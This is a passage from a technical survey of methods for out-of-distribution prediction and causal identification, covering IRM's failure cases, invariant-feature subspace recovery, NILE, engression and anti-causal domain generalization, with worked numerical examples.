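Invariant risk minimization (IRM) searches for a representation, a function that turns the raw input into features. It requires that a single classifier on top of these features be optimal in every training environment. Among the representations that meet this requirement, it picks the one with the lowest total training risk. Suppose 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another. The best weight for grass then differs between the countries, so a representation that includes it should fail the requirement. Because this search is hard to carry out, Arjovsky and colleagues also propose a simplified version, IRMv1. It treats the representation φ as the complete predictor and minimizes the sum over training environments of

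R_e(φ) + λ (slope of R_e(wφ) in w, at w = 1)²,

where R_e is the risk in environment e and λ is a weight. The penalty is zero if rescaling the predictor would not lower its risk in any environment.

### Each environment rules out one direction

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many training environments IRM needs in a simple model. The label Y is 1 or −1, here with equal probability. Given Y, the stable features s are Gaussian with mean Yμ and variance τ² in each direction, and the q unstable features u in environment e are Gaussian with mean Yν_e and variance σ_e² in each direction. Only ν_e and σ_e change between environments. The learner observes a one-to-one function of s and u and has unlimited data from each training environment.

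If that function is linear, any linear predictor has the form φ = cᵀs + bᵀu. The log-odds of the label given φ are 2φ times the mean of φ in class 1, divided by its variance within a class. IRM requires this ratio to be the same in every environment, and we can rescale φ so that it equals 1. The requirement is then

bᵀν_e − σ_e²‖b‖² = τ²‖c‖² − cᵀμ

for every e. Since the right-hand side does not depend on the environment, comparing any environment with the first gives

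bᵀ(ν_e − ν₁) = (σ_e² − σ₁²)‖b‖².

When the variances are equal, b must be orthogonal to every difference ν_e − ν₁. This is the same span condition as for observed inputs, with differences in class means in place of shifts. Each environment after the first supplies one vector of differences, so covering q unstable features takes q + 1 environments. With fewer environments, some combination of unstable features has the same distribution given the label in every training environment, and no method can distinguish it from a stable feature.

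Such combinations can pass IRM's test even when the variances are unequal. Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals. It can use one stable feature, with μ = 0.5 and τ² = 1, and two unstable ones: image brightness and the number of visible cables. In the first hospital, sick patients have brighter images, with ν₁ = (1, 0) and σ₁² = 1. In the second, they have more cables, with ν₂ = (0, 2) and σ₂² = 2. The sum of the unstable features has class means ±1 and variance 2 in the first hospital, and class means ±2 and variance 4 in the second. In both, the log-odds given this sum equal the sum itself. The table shows the accuracy of three predictors, including in a new hospital that resembles the first except that healthy patients have the brighter images.

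| Predictor | First hospital | Second hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Sum of unstable features | 76% | 84% | 24% |
| Stable feature plus that sum | 81% | 87% | 39% |

All three satisfy IRM's requirement, and IRM prefers the third to the first because its training risk is lower.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this happens whenever there are at most q environments and their vectors ν_e are linearly independent. Some predictor then meets the requirement, uses unstable features and has a lower training risk than the best stable predictor. Another predictor can use only unstable features and beat the stable one in every environment where those features are informative enough, as in the second row of the table. If there are more than q environments, then by the theorem every predictor that meets the requirement ignores the unstable features,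 apart from degenerate cases.

### The case of exactly one extra environment

The proof of that last claim assumes a condition on the variances that cannot hold with exactly q + 1 environments. Dividing IRM's requirement by ‖b‖² shows that a predictor can use unstable features only if σ_e² is a linear function of ν_e plus a constant. With q + 1 environments in general position, such a function always exists, just as a line passes through any two points. Whether IRM then fails depends on the stable features.

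Suppose there is one stable feature with μ = τ² = 1 and one unstable feature, which has mean 2 and variance 1 in the first environment and mean 5 and variance 3 in the second. The sum of the two features has class means ±3 and variance 2 in the first environment, and class means ±6 and variance 4 in the second, so its log-odds are three times the sum in both. Predictions from the sum are right at least 98% of the time in training, compared with 84% for the stable feature alone. If the unstable mean changes to −2 with variance 1, the sum's accuracy falls to 24%. IRM fails here with two environments and a single unstable feature. With q + 2 environments, a linear fit to the variances exists only by coincidence, so the theorem's conclusion holds for almost all parameter values.

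In practice IRM may still do well with q + 1 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated three stable features and six unstable features that allowed almost perfect accuracy in training. When they reversed the unstable correlations, IRM with up to six environments failed about as badly as ordinary training, but with seven or more it did much better. Training was unstable, and they had to tune λ and the learning rate carefully to keep IRM from collapsing to the ordinary solution. In a few runs IRM found the stable predictor with only six environments, perhaps because the optimizer did not find the unstable predictor that scored better.

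### Linear general position

Arjovsky and colleagues had given an earlier condition for regression, which allows non-Gaussian data and arbitrary correlations between the unstable features and the outcome noise. The outcome is a linear function of the stable features plus noise ξ, and the d observed inputs X are a linear mixture of all the features. A representation of rank r keeps r independent combinations of the inputs. The environments are in linear general position of degree r if there are more than d − r + d/r of them and, for every nonzero vector x, the vectors

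E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xξ],

one from each environment, span more than d − r dimensions.

To see why this is enough, let x be the difference between the coefficients IRM learns and the stable ones. If the learned classifier is optimal in an environment, the representation maps that environment's vector to zero. A representation of rank r maps only a (d − r)-dimensional subspace to zero, so the vectors cannot span more than d − r dimensions unless x = 0.

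Under this condition, a rank-3 representation needs ten environments when three stable and six unstable features are observed through nine inputs. It would need 1,331 if the same features were spread over 1,000 pixels. Rosenfeld and colleagues object to this dependence on the number of raw inputs. They also note that the theorem does not specify the rank of IRM's solution.

### Nonlinear features

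When the observed input is a nonlinear function of the features, the number of training environments is no longer a useful guide. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features when the vector of unstable features, u, lies in a ball around one of the training class means, and matches the ordinary risk-minimizing predictor everywhere else. In high dimensions, nearly all training inputs lie inside the balls. With 200 unstable features of variance 1 and balls of radius 20, fewer than one training input in 70 billion falls outside. The IRMv1 penalty is proportional to the square of that fraction, so it is close to zero.

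In a test environment whose class means are far enough from all the training means, almost every input falls outside the balls. The predictor then behaves like one from ordinary training, and if the unstable correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time. Gaussian features have unlimited support, so the training distributions technically cover the test inputs, but no realistic sample would contain examples from that region. Preventing this failure would require training environments that roughly cover the space of possible environments, and ordinary training should also do well with those.

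### Failures that more environments do not cure

IRMv1 can also fail when there are plenty of environments, because its penalty checks only the overall scale of a predictor. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show this with two inputs that each equal 1 or −1. X₁ agrees with the label 90% of the time everywhere. X₂ agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. For squared error, the penalty is zero if E[φ²] = E[φY]. Writing φ = pX₁ + rX₂ and n_e = E[X₂Y], this becomes

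p² + r² + 1.6·p·r·n_e = 0.8p + r·n_e.

Both sides are linear in n_e, so a predictor that satisfies the equation for two values of n_e satisfies it for all of them. The stable predictor 0.8X₁ is one solution, and 0.625X₁ + 0.331X₂ is another. The second predictor has risks of 0.30 and 0.33 in the two training environments, compared with 0.36 for the stable predictor, so IRMv1 with a large λ selects the second. In a new environment where X₂ agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the second predictor's risk is 0.76, while the stable predictor's is still 0.36 and that of ordinary training is about 0.6. Adding training environments leads IRMv1 to the stable predictor only if they lower X₂'s average agreement with the label to about 71%.

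The original IRM allows any classifier on top of the representation, and it rejects the bad solution because the average label at a given value of φ differs between environments. But it can still select a bad predictor when several are invariant. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, the average label is 0.3X₁ given X₁ and 0.3X₂ given X₂ in every environment, and no invariant predictor can use both inputs. X₂ varies more than X₁ in training, so IRM selects the predictor that uses X₂. In other environments, X₂ is nearly always 0 and predicts almost nothing.

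Kamath and colleagues also asked when invariance across training environments extends to new ones. They describe each environment by a parameter θ and let the distribution of inputs and labels vary with it. If we assume only that the distribution varies continuously, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the distribution can vary differently outside the range they cover. If the variation is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it locally, and the inputs and labels take finitely many values, two environments are almost always enough for the original IRM. An analytic function's behaviour in one small region determines it everywhere else, so this assumption provides information about new environments that the training data do not.

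Finite samples also cause problems for exact invariance. When Kamath and colleagues slightly perturbed the agreement rates in three environments, as sampling would, only the constant predictor 0 still met IRMv1's condition exactly. A moderate λ avoids this, but there is no principled way to choose λ.

### Using means and covariances directly

IRM uses the data only through the best classifier. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) uses the class means and covariances directly. Its first algorithm, ISR-Mean, computes the average input in class 1 for each environment. In the linear model, these averages differ only because of the unstable features. With q + 1 environments in general position, the differences identify all the unstable directions, and the algorithm trains a classifier on the remaining directions. ISR-Mean succeeds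 in the example with unstable means 2 and 5, so IRM fails there because of its objective, not because the data lack information.

With more than two classes, each environment can supply more than one difference. Wang and Balasubramaniam (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, prove that about q/K + 1 environments suffice for K classes. For 12 unstable features and three classes, that is five environments instead of 13. This can only work if the class means shift in different directions, since three classes that move together supply only one vector. For regression, their algorithm still needs q + 1 environments.

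As with observed inputs, changes in variance can further reduce the number of environments needed. ISR-Cov, the other algorithm by Wang and colleagues, takes the covariance matrix of class 1 in two environments and subtracts one from the other. The stable part cancels, leaving a matrix that is zero exactly on the combinations without unstable features. Two environments are enough for any q, provided the variance of every unstable feature changes between them. Wang and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that the unstable features share one variance, which differs between the two environments. If it differs only slightly, sampling noise can hide the change.

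In simulations with five stable and five unstable features, ISR-Mean matched the ideal stable predictor once there were more than five environments, and ISR-Cov matched it with only two environments when the variances differed. Wang and colleagues also applied both algorithms to features from neural networks trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with water and land backgrounds as the two environments. ISR-Cov raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 63% to 82% for ordinarily trained networks, but by only 0.2 points for networks already trained to do well on the worst combination. The test images had the same two kinds of background as the training images, so these results are weak evidence about performance on new backgrounds.

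### A logarithmic number of environments

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, drop the assumption that all unstable features have the same variance and let their covariance matrix in each environment be arbitrary, apart from an added random component that is independent between environments. Their algorithm splits the environments into small groups and uses a fresh group in each round. It finds the largest set of feature combinations whose second moments, given the label, agree across the group, and discards the rest. Stable combinations always pass, while an unstable one that passes by coincidence is unlikely to pass again in the next group. Each round removes at least about half of the remaining unstable dimensions, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of q, with about ten rounds enough to reduce 1,024 dimensions to one.

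The random component does not help IRM. Chen and colleagues prove that with at most q environments and linearly independent class means, some combination of unstable features still meets IRM's requirement. They also show that ordinary training can do worse than chance when the unstable means reverse. Even a logarithmic number of environments is more than is strictly necessary in this model. The difference between two random covariance matrices almost surely involves every unstable direction, so the subtraction in ISR-Cov would work with two environments. Chen and colleagues mention a simple algorithm that needs only a constant number, but call it extremely brittle and too dependent on the model. They consider feature matching more useful because it extends to neural networks and real data.

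All these reductions in the number of environments depend on the stable features having the same distribution given the label in every environment. IRM requires only that the label depend on those features in the same way. If pneumonia cases at one hospital are more advanced, a genuine sign of the disease may be more pronounced in its patients. ISR-Mean would treat that sign as unstable and discard it, even if a given appearance of the lungs implied the same probability of pneumonia in every hospital.

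### Three environments when every noise term shifts

For observed variables, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove in *Causal learning with the invariance principle* that a base environment and two auxiliary ones can determine the whole causal graph, however many variables it has. The mechanisms may be nonlinear but must stay the same across environments, and the noise terms must be independent and recoverable from the variables.

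Suppose X₁ causes X₂. The log-density of the two variables differs between the base environment and an auxiliary one, and the slope of this difference in the direction of X₂ is a product of two factors. One depends only on the noise in X₂, and the other on the unknown mechanism. The second auxiliary environment gives another product with the same mechanism factor, so dividing one slope by the other cancels that factor. The ratio depends only on the noise in X₂ and is independent of X₁. The corresponding ratio for X₁ generally depends on X₂, and this asymmetry reveals the direction of the effect. In larger graphs, the algorithm uses this test to find a variable that affects no others, removes it, and repeats. In simulations with three environments, it got about 10% of the edges in the wrong order with three variables and 30% with 20 variables, while methods designed for a single environment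 did no better than random ordering.

The theorem also requires that there is no hidden confounding and that every noise term shifts between the base environment and the auxiliary ones. Three environments are enough because together they shift every variable. The theorem assumes the causal variables are observed, so it does not cover features hidden in pixels. Montagna and Locatello show that one can detect from the data when some noise terms have not shifted, but it is an open question how much of the graph is then identifiable.

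## Restoring identification by restricting the prediction function

The impossibility theorem for continuous functions depends on a function that equals f on the training support but differs from it elsewhere. Christiansen and colleagues exclude such functions by assuming that any two functions in the class that agree on the whole training support agree everywhere. They prove that generalization is then possible for every well-behaved set of interventions on the inputs, as long as the data identify f on the support (Proposition 4.4). All observationally equivalent models now have the same causal function at every possible input, so the earlier proof for test inputs inside the support works for all test inputs.

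### Function classes that satisfy the condition

If the class contains all sums and multiples of its members, it also contains their differences, so we only need to check that any member that is zero on the support is zero everywhere.

One such class consists of all linear combinations c₁ν₁(x) + … + c_kν_k(x) of k known functions. The class satisfies the condition if the matrix E[ν(X)ν(X)ᵀ] is invertible, where ν(X) is the vector of the functions' values. If cᵀν is zero on the support, then cᵀE[ν(X)ν(X)ᵀ]c = 0, and because the matrix is invertible, c must be 0.

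In the earlier example where every patient receives the average dose of at least one of two drugs, the functions x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ fail this test because x₁x₂ is zero for every patient. Dropping x₁x₂ makes the matrix invertible but requires assuming that the drugs do not interact. Including a group of patients with above-average doses of both drugs also makes it invertible, without that assumption.

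A class can pass the test and still be of little practical use. The sine function and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, from an earlier example, are not multiples of each other on [−π, π], so the data identify any combination of the two. But they are so close that separating them by six standard errors takes more than 700,000 observations if the outcome noise has standard deviation 1.

The other class that Christiansen and colleagues describe allows any differentiable function on the support but requires it to continue linearly outside, following the tangent at the nearest support point. If f(x) = x on [−1, 1], then f(2) = 2, which excludes the rival whose slope jumps to 21. The support must have a non-empty interior, since otherwise the values of f on it may not determine its slope in every direction.

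### NILE

Christiansen and colleagues built an estimator for this class called NILE, the "nonlinear intervention-robust linear extrapolator". It handles one input X and one instrument Z, in five steps:

1. Take the smallest and largest training inputs as a and b. Between them, represent f as a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. The experiments use 50 basis functions, so there are 50 coefficients to estimate.
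2. Apply a second set of 50 spline functions to Z. This supplies the 50 instruments that a linear instrumental-variable method needs for 50 coefficients.
3. Choose the coefficients that minimize the squared error, plus λ times the squared size of the part of the residuals that a smooth function of Z explains, plus a penalty on the curvature of f. Cross-validation sets the amount of smoothing.
4. Find the smallest λ at which a test at the 5% level no longer rejects the hypothesis that the residuals have mean zero and the same variance at every value of Z. Multiply the curvature penalty by 1 + λ and refit.
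5. Continue the fitted curve along its tangents below a and above b.

At λ = 0 this is ordinary spline regression with a linear continuation, and as λ grows it approaches two-stage least squares. The rule for choosing λ comes from PULSE. Using two-stage least squares directly would be risky with so many coefficients. In the extreme case, where there are as many instruments as observations, the instruments fit the data perfectly and the method reduces to ordinary regression, with all its confounding bias.

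NILE estimates the causal function, which is worst-case optimal if at least one intervention removes the confounding. Christiansen and colleagues prove that, in that case, NILE's robust risk converges to the smallest possible value as the sample grows. The proof treats a, b and the smoothing settings as fixed and requires f to belong to the assumed class.

The simulations used data sets of 200 observations in which X is a weighted sum of Z, a confounder H and independent noise, and the outcome noise is ξ = 0.3H + 0.2N. Z, H, N and the noise in X are uniform on [−1, 1]. The 100 causal functions drawn for the simulations are linear outside the middle 90% of the training inputs, and interventions then set X to fixed values as far out as ±2. The smallest possible robust risk is the variance of ξ, about 0.043.

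Without confounding, the average λ was 0.015 and NILE was indistinguishable from ordinary regression. The average λ rose to 2.4 and then 5.1 as confounding increased. The nonparametric instrumental-variable method mentioned earlier was slightly better than NILE inside the training range, but worse under strong interventions. When Z had no effect on X, NILE again matched ordinary regression. With strong instruments, it clearly beat both alternatives outside the training range.

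Those functions satisfied NILE's assumption by design. In another simulation, Christiansen and colleagues gave the functions random curvature of up to 4 in the outer regions. With a curvature of 4, f is 2 away from its tangent one unit into such a region, so even extrapolating along the exact tangent gives a squared error of 4, almost 100 times the variance of ξ. NILE's performance fell as the curvature increased, but linear extrapolation still did better than the alternatives.

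The method extends in principle to several inputs, but Christiansen and colleagues note that the computation becomes burdensome even in small dimensions.

### A limit on the slope

A user who is unwilling to assume a linear continuation may still know that f cannot change too fast. Suppose the slope of f is at most K in every direction, and let δ be the largest distance from any possible test input to the training support. Each such function can change by at most Kδ between a test input and the nearest support point, so two that agree on the support can differ by at most 2Kδ at the test input.

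Let g be any function in this class that equals f on the support, and let f̃ be the causal function in an equivalent model. The error of g in that model is ξ + f̃(X) − g(X), so its risk exceeds the variance of ξ by

E[(f̃(X) − g(X))²] + 2E[ξ(f̃(X) − g(X))] ≤ 4δ²K² + 4δK·sd(ξ).

If at least one intervention removes the confounding, the variance of ξ is also the smallest possible robust risk, so the right-hand side bounds the excess robust risk of g in every equivalent model (Proposition 4.5). If every intervention removes the confounding, ξ is independent of X and the bound is 4δ²K².

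When all the interventions preserve the confounding, the best predictor usually differs from f. If g is worst-case optimal in one of the equivalent models, its excess robust risk in any other is at most 12δ²K² + 32δK·sd(ξ) (Proposition 4.6). This bound is higher because the best achievable risk can also change between models. If g is only approximately optimal, the bound has further terms. The table shows the bounds for K = 2 and sd(ξ) = 1.

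| Distance δ | All interventions remove confounding | At least one removes it | All preserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 6.88 |
| 1 | 16 | 24 | 112 |

Since the outcome noise has variance 1, most of these guarantees are useful only close to the support. The bounds in the last column are also looser than necessary. At δ = 0.1, a predictor that equals the causal function on the support has a robust risk of at most 1.96 in every equivalent model. Its excess risk is therefore also at most 1.96, even if the best predictor makes no errors. With these values of K and sd(ξ), Proposition 4.6 gives a smaller upper bound than this argument only when δ is below about 0.018. Christiansen and colleagues leave open how much tighter their bounds could be.

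Choosing the continuation carefully also reduces the worst-case error. If f(x) = x on [−1, 1] and K = 2, then f(2) can be almost anywhere between −1 and 3. The worst prediction in this range has a squared error of up to 16, as in the first column of the table. The linear continuation predicts 2 and has a squared error of up to 9. The constant continuation predicts 1 and has a squared error of at most 4, so it is safer when only the slope limit is known.

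### Limits taken from the training data

The training data give a lower bound on K, the steepest slope inside the support, but no upper bound. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) fix an order q and assume that, in each direction, the function's qth derivative outside the support stays between the smallest and largest values it takes inside.

Taylor's theorem then gives a lower and an upper bound on f(x) from every support point, and Pfister and Bühlmann keep the tightest of each. For q = 1, the upper bound is the smallest value, over all support points x₀, of f(x₀) plus the distance from x₀ to x times the largest slope observed in that direction. They prove that any function that equals f on the support and satisfies the derivative condition lies between the bounds. As a partial converse, they show that on a closed and bounded domain,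 functions whose derivatives stay within the observed range come arbitrarily close to each bound.

The choice of q matters. Suppose f(x) = x² on the training support [0, 1]. The slope there ranges from 0 to 2, so with q = 1 the limits at x = 2 are 1 and 3. The second derivative is always 2, so with q = 2 both limits are 4. If f continues as x² beyond 1, then f(2) = 4 and only the q = 2 limits are right. If f instead becomes a straight line of slope 2 beyond 1, the training data are the same, but f(2) = 3 and only the q = 1 limits are right.

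An analyst can add these limits to any existing nonparametric estimate without first estimating the support. The limits coincide on the support, so with enough data the conclusions there do not change. They widen where few observations are nearby and the function could vary a lot, and Pfister and Bühlmann use this widening to measure how much a prediction relies on extrapolation.

The method applies to features of the distribution of Y given X, such as its mean or a quantile. Under hidden confounding, a shift in the inputs can change this distribution. One can apply the same limits to a causal function instead, but Pfister and Bühlmann point out that this also requires the usual causal assumptions.

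### Noise added before the nonlinearity

The methods so far use only the values of f on the support. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) also uses the spread of the outcomes. Its model is Y = g(X + N), where the noise N is independent of X and is added before the nonlinear function g is applied. A patient with dose 2 and N = 1 therefore has the outcome g(3). (The model also allows an extra linear term in X.) In the more usual model, Y = g(X) + N, the noise shifts the outcome up or down but provides no information about g at other inputs.

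Suppose g is increasing, training doses go up to 2, and N is uniform on [−1, 1]. A quarter of the patients with dose 2 have N above 0.5, so the upper quartile of their outcomes is g(2.5). This is also the median outcome at a dose of 2.5, which nobody received. To use this relationship, we must know that the upper quartile of N is 0.5. We can learn this inside the support, where the upper quartile of outcomes at dose 1 equals the median at dose 1.5.

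Shen and Meinshausen prove that if the noise N is symmetric and never exceeds a limit N_max, the training distribution determines g up to N_max beyond the largest training input. They assume that g is strictly monotone, twice differentiable and nonlinear, and that the training inputs cover everything below their maximum. A larger N_max therefore allows extrapolation further beyond the training inputs, and unbounded noise allows it everywhere. If the noise enters after g, monotonicity is not enough to determine g outside the support, and predictions there can differ without limit.

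The result is strongest for the median. Squared-error prediction requires the mean, which depends on g at every value of X + N, including some beyond the range that the data determine. Suppose also that the slope of g is at most 2. Half a unit beyond the support in the example above, the training distribution determines the median exactly, but the means of two models that fit it can differ by up to 0.125. Two functions fitted by ordinary regression can differ by up to 1 there.

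To exploit this, the fitted model has to match the whole distribution of Y given X. Engression trains a neural network that takes X and random noise as inputs and generates outcomes. If Ŷ and Ŷ′ are two independent draws for the same X, it minimizes

E|Y − Ŷ| − ½E|Ŷ − Ŷ′|.

The first term alone would make the network predict the median every time. The second term rewards spread, and the combined loss is smallest when the generated distribution is the true one.

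Shen and Meinshausen also examined the case where the noise actually enters after the nonlinearity. They considered quadratic functions and only two training inputs, where ordinary quadratic regression has infinitely many solutions. Engression converges to the straight line through the average outcomes at those two inputs. This fallback is stable, but its error grows with distance from the training inputs. For example, if the true function is x + x² and the training inputs are 1 and 2, the line is 4x − 2. It predicts 10 at x = 3, where the truth is 12, and 38 at x = 10, where the truth is 110.

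An empirical test of engression used 30 pairs of variables from fields such as climate science and public health. Each data set was split at a quantile of the input, with training on one side and testing on the other. Varying the quantile, the side and the direction of prediction gave 590 configurations. With settings chosen by cross-validation, engression's squared error was more than 30% above that of the best method in 12% of configurations, compared with 34% for linear regression, 41% for a neural network trained on squared error and 62% for quantile regression forests. Almost every pair appears in both directions, and unless the relationship is linear, the noise assumption must fail in at least one direction. The good results therefore do not depend on the assumption holding exactly.

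Engression does not solve the problem of hidden confounding, because Shen and Meinshausen assume that the distribution of Y given X is the same at training and test time.

### Learning features that shift linearly

Another option is to assume that a nonlinear problem becomes linear after a suitable transformation of the inputs. For example, if doctors adjust doses by percentages, a change in policy multiplies the dose, which adds a constant to its logarithm. Researchers in representation learning study when the training distribution determines such a transformation.

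Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues use this approach when the relevant features are hidden. As Sola and colleagues describe it, their method assumes that these features respond linearly to Z and that the noise in them can take any value. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses the inputs and then reconstructs them, and forces the compressed features to depend linearly on Z. This recovers the hidden features up to an affine transformation, meaning that they may be shifted, rescaled and mixed with one another.

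As with observed inputs, the outcome can depend nonlinearly on the features, because the noise has unlimited range and so covers every region that a new setting of Z could reach. If the noise had a limited range, we would again need an assumption about how the function continues beyond the covered region.

Sola and colleagues aim to predict robustly under shifts of limited strength. They assume that a vector of hidden features φ(X) and the outcome Y follow a linear causal model, and that every environment except one training environment adds a random shift to this model. Their method learns the features with an autoencoder trained to make them close to Gaussian in each environment, then applies DRIG to these features instead of the original inputs. An affine transformation of the features does no harm because, after centring, the linear coefficients can compensate for it.

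The resulting predictor provably has the smallest robust risk among all square-integrable functions, not just linear ones. This result requires a condition on the average test shift, and the noise and shifts must be elliptical, a family that includes Gaussian and multivariate t distributions. In the Gaussian case, the worst shift for predictors that are linear in the features always has the largest allowed second moment, and we can take it to be Gaussian with mean zero. Under that shift, the mean of Y given the features is linear, so no nonlinear function can beat the best linear one.

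The allowed shifts are the same as for DRIG, but in feature space, so the method does not protect against shifts in a feature direction that never varied between the training environments, at any γ. The linear span condition therefore also applies here, but to features that the analyst first has to recover.

The recovery step needs its own restrictions. One result that Sola and colleagues rely on assumes Gaussian features in each environment and a piecewise affine map from the features to the inputs, and another assumes a polynomial map. Even if the features have unlimited support, a network trained on a finite sample has to extrapolate to feature values far from any in that sample.

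Sola and colleagues applied the method to single-cell data and also ran simulations with two hidden features, ten inputs and five training environments of 2,000 observations each. When they drew the test data from a skewed distribution that violates the theorem's assumptions, they saw no sign that the method performed worse relative to ordinary training or IRM. They suggest one could probably relax the elliptical assumption.

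### Can training data test the restriction?

The main objection to all these methods is that training data cannot be used to test how a function behaves outside the support. Holding out the largest training inputs checks whether the trend continues up to the edge of the data, but the function that equals x up to 1 and then has slope 21 passes every such check. The noise assumption in engression is partly testable, because it implies relationships between the outcome distributions at different training inputs. But even if these relationships hold exactly, the mechanism could change just beyond the largest training input.

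Pfister and Bühlmann accept that extrapolation is impossible without additional assumptions, and point out that many nonparametric methods already make one implicitly. Tree ensembles, for example, extrapolate as constants. Pfister and Bühlmann state their assumption about derivatives explicitly and report a range when it does not determine a single value. This is a good reason to prefer their range to a prediction that rests on an unstated assumption, though the range is only as reliable as the assumption behind it.

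Christiansen and colleagues consider linear continuation a reasonable default when there is no specific background knowledge, but NILE can use any other rule that determines the function from its values on the support. Their simulations with added curvature support the default only for the kind of function they sampled. Shen and Meinshausen report 590 tests on real data, which is much broader evidence. However, the withheld observations in those tests came from the same data sets as the training observations, so the results are weaker evidence of how the method would perform at a new hospital or under a new treatment policy.

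Knowledge of the subject can justify a particular way of extrapolating beyond the training data. If a drug acts by binding to a limited number of receptors, its effect must level off at high doses. This is good reason to reject a linear extrapolation, even if every dose in the training data lies on the straight part of the curve.

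## Restoring identification by assumptions about causes and shifts

Restricting the shape of f does not remove hidden confounding. In the linear model f is already linear, yet the training data leave open a vector α, orthogonal to the training span S, that moves part of the association between inputs and outcome from the causal coefficients into the noise. In the reference environment,

E[XY] = Σ_ηβ∗ + Σ_ηξ.

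The data determine E[XY] and Σ_η, so knowing either β∗ or Σ_ηξ gives the other. The worst-case optimal predictor then follows for every test shift, including shifts outside S. An assumption about causes can determine one of these two quantities, or an assumption about the test shifts can make α irrelevant.

### No hidden confounding

If no unobserved variable affects both the inputs and Y, and no input is an effect of Y, then Σ_ηξ = 0. Ordinary regression then recovers β∗, which is the worst-case optimal predictor for every M.

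In the two-drug example, assuming that the dose of drug 2 is unconfounded sets α to zero and selects the causal world. Assuming this of both drugs conflicts with the data. Without confounding, regression would give the same coefficients in every hospital, but it gives drug 1 a coefficient of 1.5 in the reference hospital and 1.1 in the other.

This comparison detects confounding only in directions that shift between the training hospitals. Suppose β∗ = (1, 0) and only the dose of drug 2 is confounded, with Σ_ηξ = (0, 1). Regression then gives (1, 1) in both hospitals, so the comparison does not detect the confounding. If a test hospital shifts the dose of drug 2 with second moment 9, the best predictor is (1, 0.1), and the robust risk of (1, 1) is 8.1 above the minimum.

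### Outcomes that cause the inputs

Sometimes the inputs are measurements of the thing we want to predict. For example, a patient's physiological state affects a sensor's readings, but the readings do not affect the patient. In this anti-causal setting β∗ = 0 and Σ_ηξ = E[XY], so labelled data from a single environment determine the best predictor for any given M. We still have to choose M, but this requires no labels.

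Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-causal domain generalization*, build a method on this observation. They assume that X = A + η, where η can be any function of Y, hidden variables and noise, and the shift A is independent of all of these. Y and η have mean zero. The training data include outcomes from a few environments and inputs from many more. A linear predictor b makes the error (Y − bᵀη) − bᵀA, and the two parts are uncorrelated, so its risk is

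E[(Y − bᵀη)²] + bᵀE[AAᵀ]b.

Only the second term changes between environments, and it does not involve Y. The method minimizes the average risk in the labelled environments plus γbᵀHb, where H is a matrix estimated from the inputs of all the environments. There are two versions:

- The mean penalty uses the covariance matrix of the environments' average inputs.
- The variance penalty uses the average of (G_e − Ḡ)², where G_e is the covariance matrix of the inputs in environment e and Ḡ is the average of these matrices.

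In both cases the solution is

b = (E[XXᵀ] + γH)⁻¹E[XY],

with expectations averaged over the labelled environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that it is worst-case optimal over all test environments in which E[AAᵀ] exceeds its labelled average by a positive semidefinite matrix that is at most γH. The proof takes one step from the formula for the risk, since such a shift adds at most γbᵀHb and the largest one adds exactly that. The mean penalty therefore protects in directions in which the environments' averages differ, and the variance penalty in directions in which their covariances differ. Despite the names, both protected sets limit only second moments, so a shift in either set may change the mean, the variance or both. One can also add the two penalties together, each with its own γ.

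The mean penalty is closely related to anchor regression. Under the anti-causal assumption, the average outcome is the same in every environment, so average residuals differ only because average inputs do. If every environment has labels and equal weight, and the pooled inputs have mean zero, the mean penalty gives the same predictor as anchor regression with γ + 1 in place of γ. Its advantage is that it can also use environments without labels, which anchor regression cannot.

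The variance penalty squares the covariance differences so that changes cannot cancel. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances 2 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 2 in another. Their sum has variance 3 in both, so a penalty on changes in the variance of the prediction would be zero for b = (1, 1), even though the sum would have variance 4 in a third environment with variances 3 and 1. The squared version gives (1, 1) a penalty of 0.5. However, squaring also makes the protected set depend on the units of measurement. Recording a dose in milligrams instead of grams multiplies its second moment by 10⁶ but the squared difference by 10¹², so the same γ then protects against shifts a million times as large. The inputs therefore need a common scale before γ has a clear meaning.

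The anti-causal assumption implies that the distribution of Y and its covariance with each input are the same in every environment, so labels from two or more environments can contradict it. In the two-drug example, the covariance between the marker and the dose of drug 1 rises from 1.5 to 5.5, so β∗ cannot be zero. The weaker assumption that drug 2 has no effect fits the data and gives α = (0, −1), as in the confounded world.

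With labels from only one environment, a mistaken causal assumption can go unnoticed. Suppose that Y = X + ξ, where X and ξ are independent with variance 1. An analyst who wrongly thinks that Y causes X, and protects against a shift in X with second moment 9, will choose a slope of 0.1. Under that shift, this slope has a risk of 9.1, while the causal slope has a risk of 1.

Environments may also affect Y directly. In an application to arterial pressure waveforms, Saengkyongam and colleagues expected patients' baseline physiology to have such an effect. They subtracted each patient's averages from the inputs and outcomes and predicted only the variation around those averages. After this step, they could use only the variance penalty.

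### Few causal effects

Another common assumption is that few inputs affect Y. Pfister and Peters (2022), in *Identifiability of Sparse Causal Effects using Instrumental Variables*, consider linear models with instruments Z. Among the coefficient vectors that leave the residual uncorrelated with Z, they choose the one with the fewest nonzero entries. If the instruments shift only the means, the vectors they choose from are β∗ + α for every α orthogonal to S.

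In the two-drug example, the candidates are (1, 1 + a) for any number a. The sparsest is (1, 0), so assuming sparsity selects the confounded world, whereas the earlier assumption that drug 2 is unconfounded selected the causal one. Both assumptions sound reasonable and fit the data.

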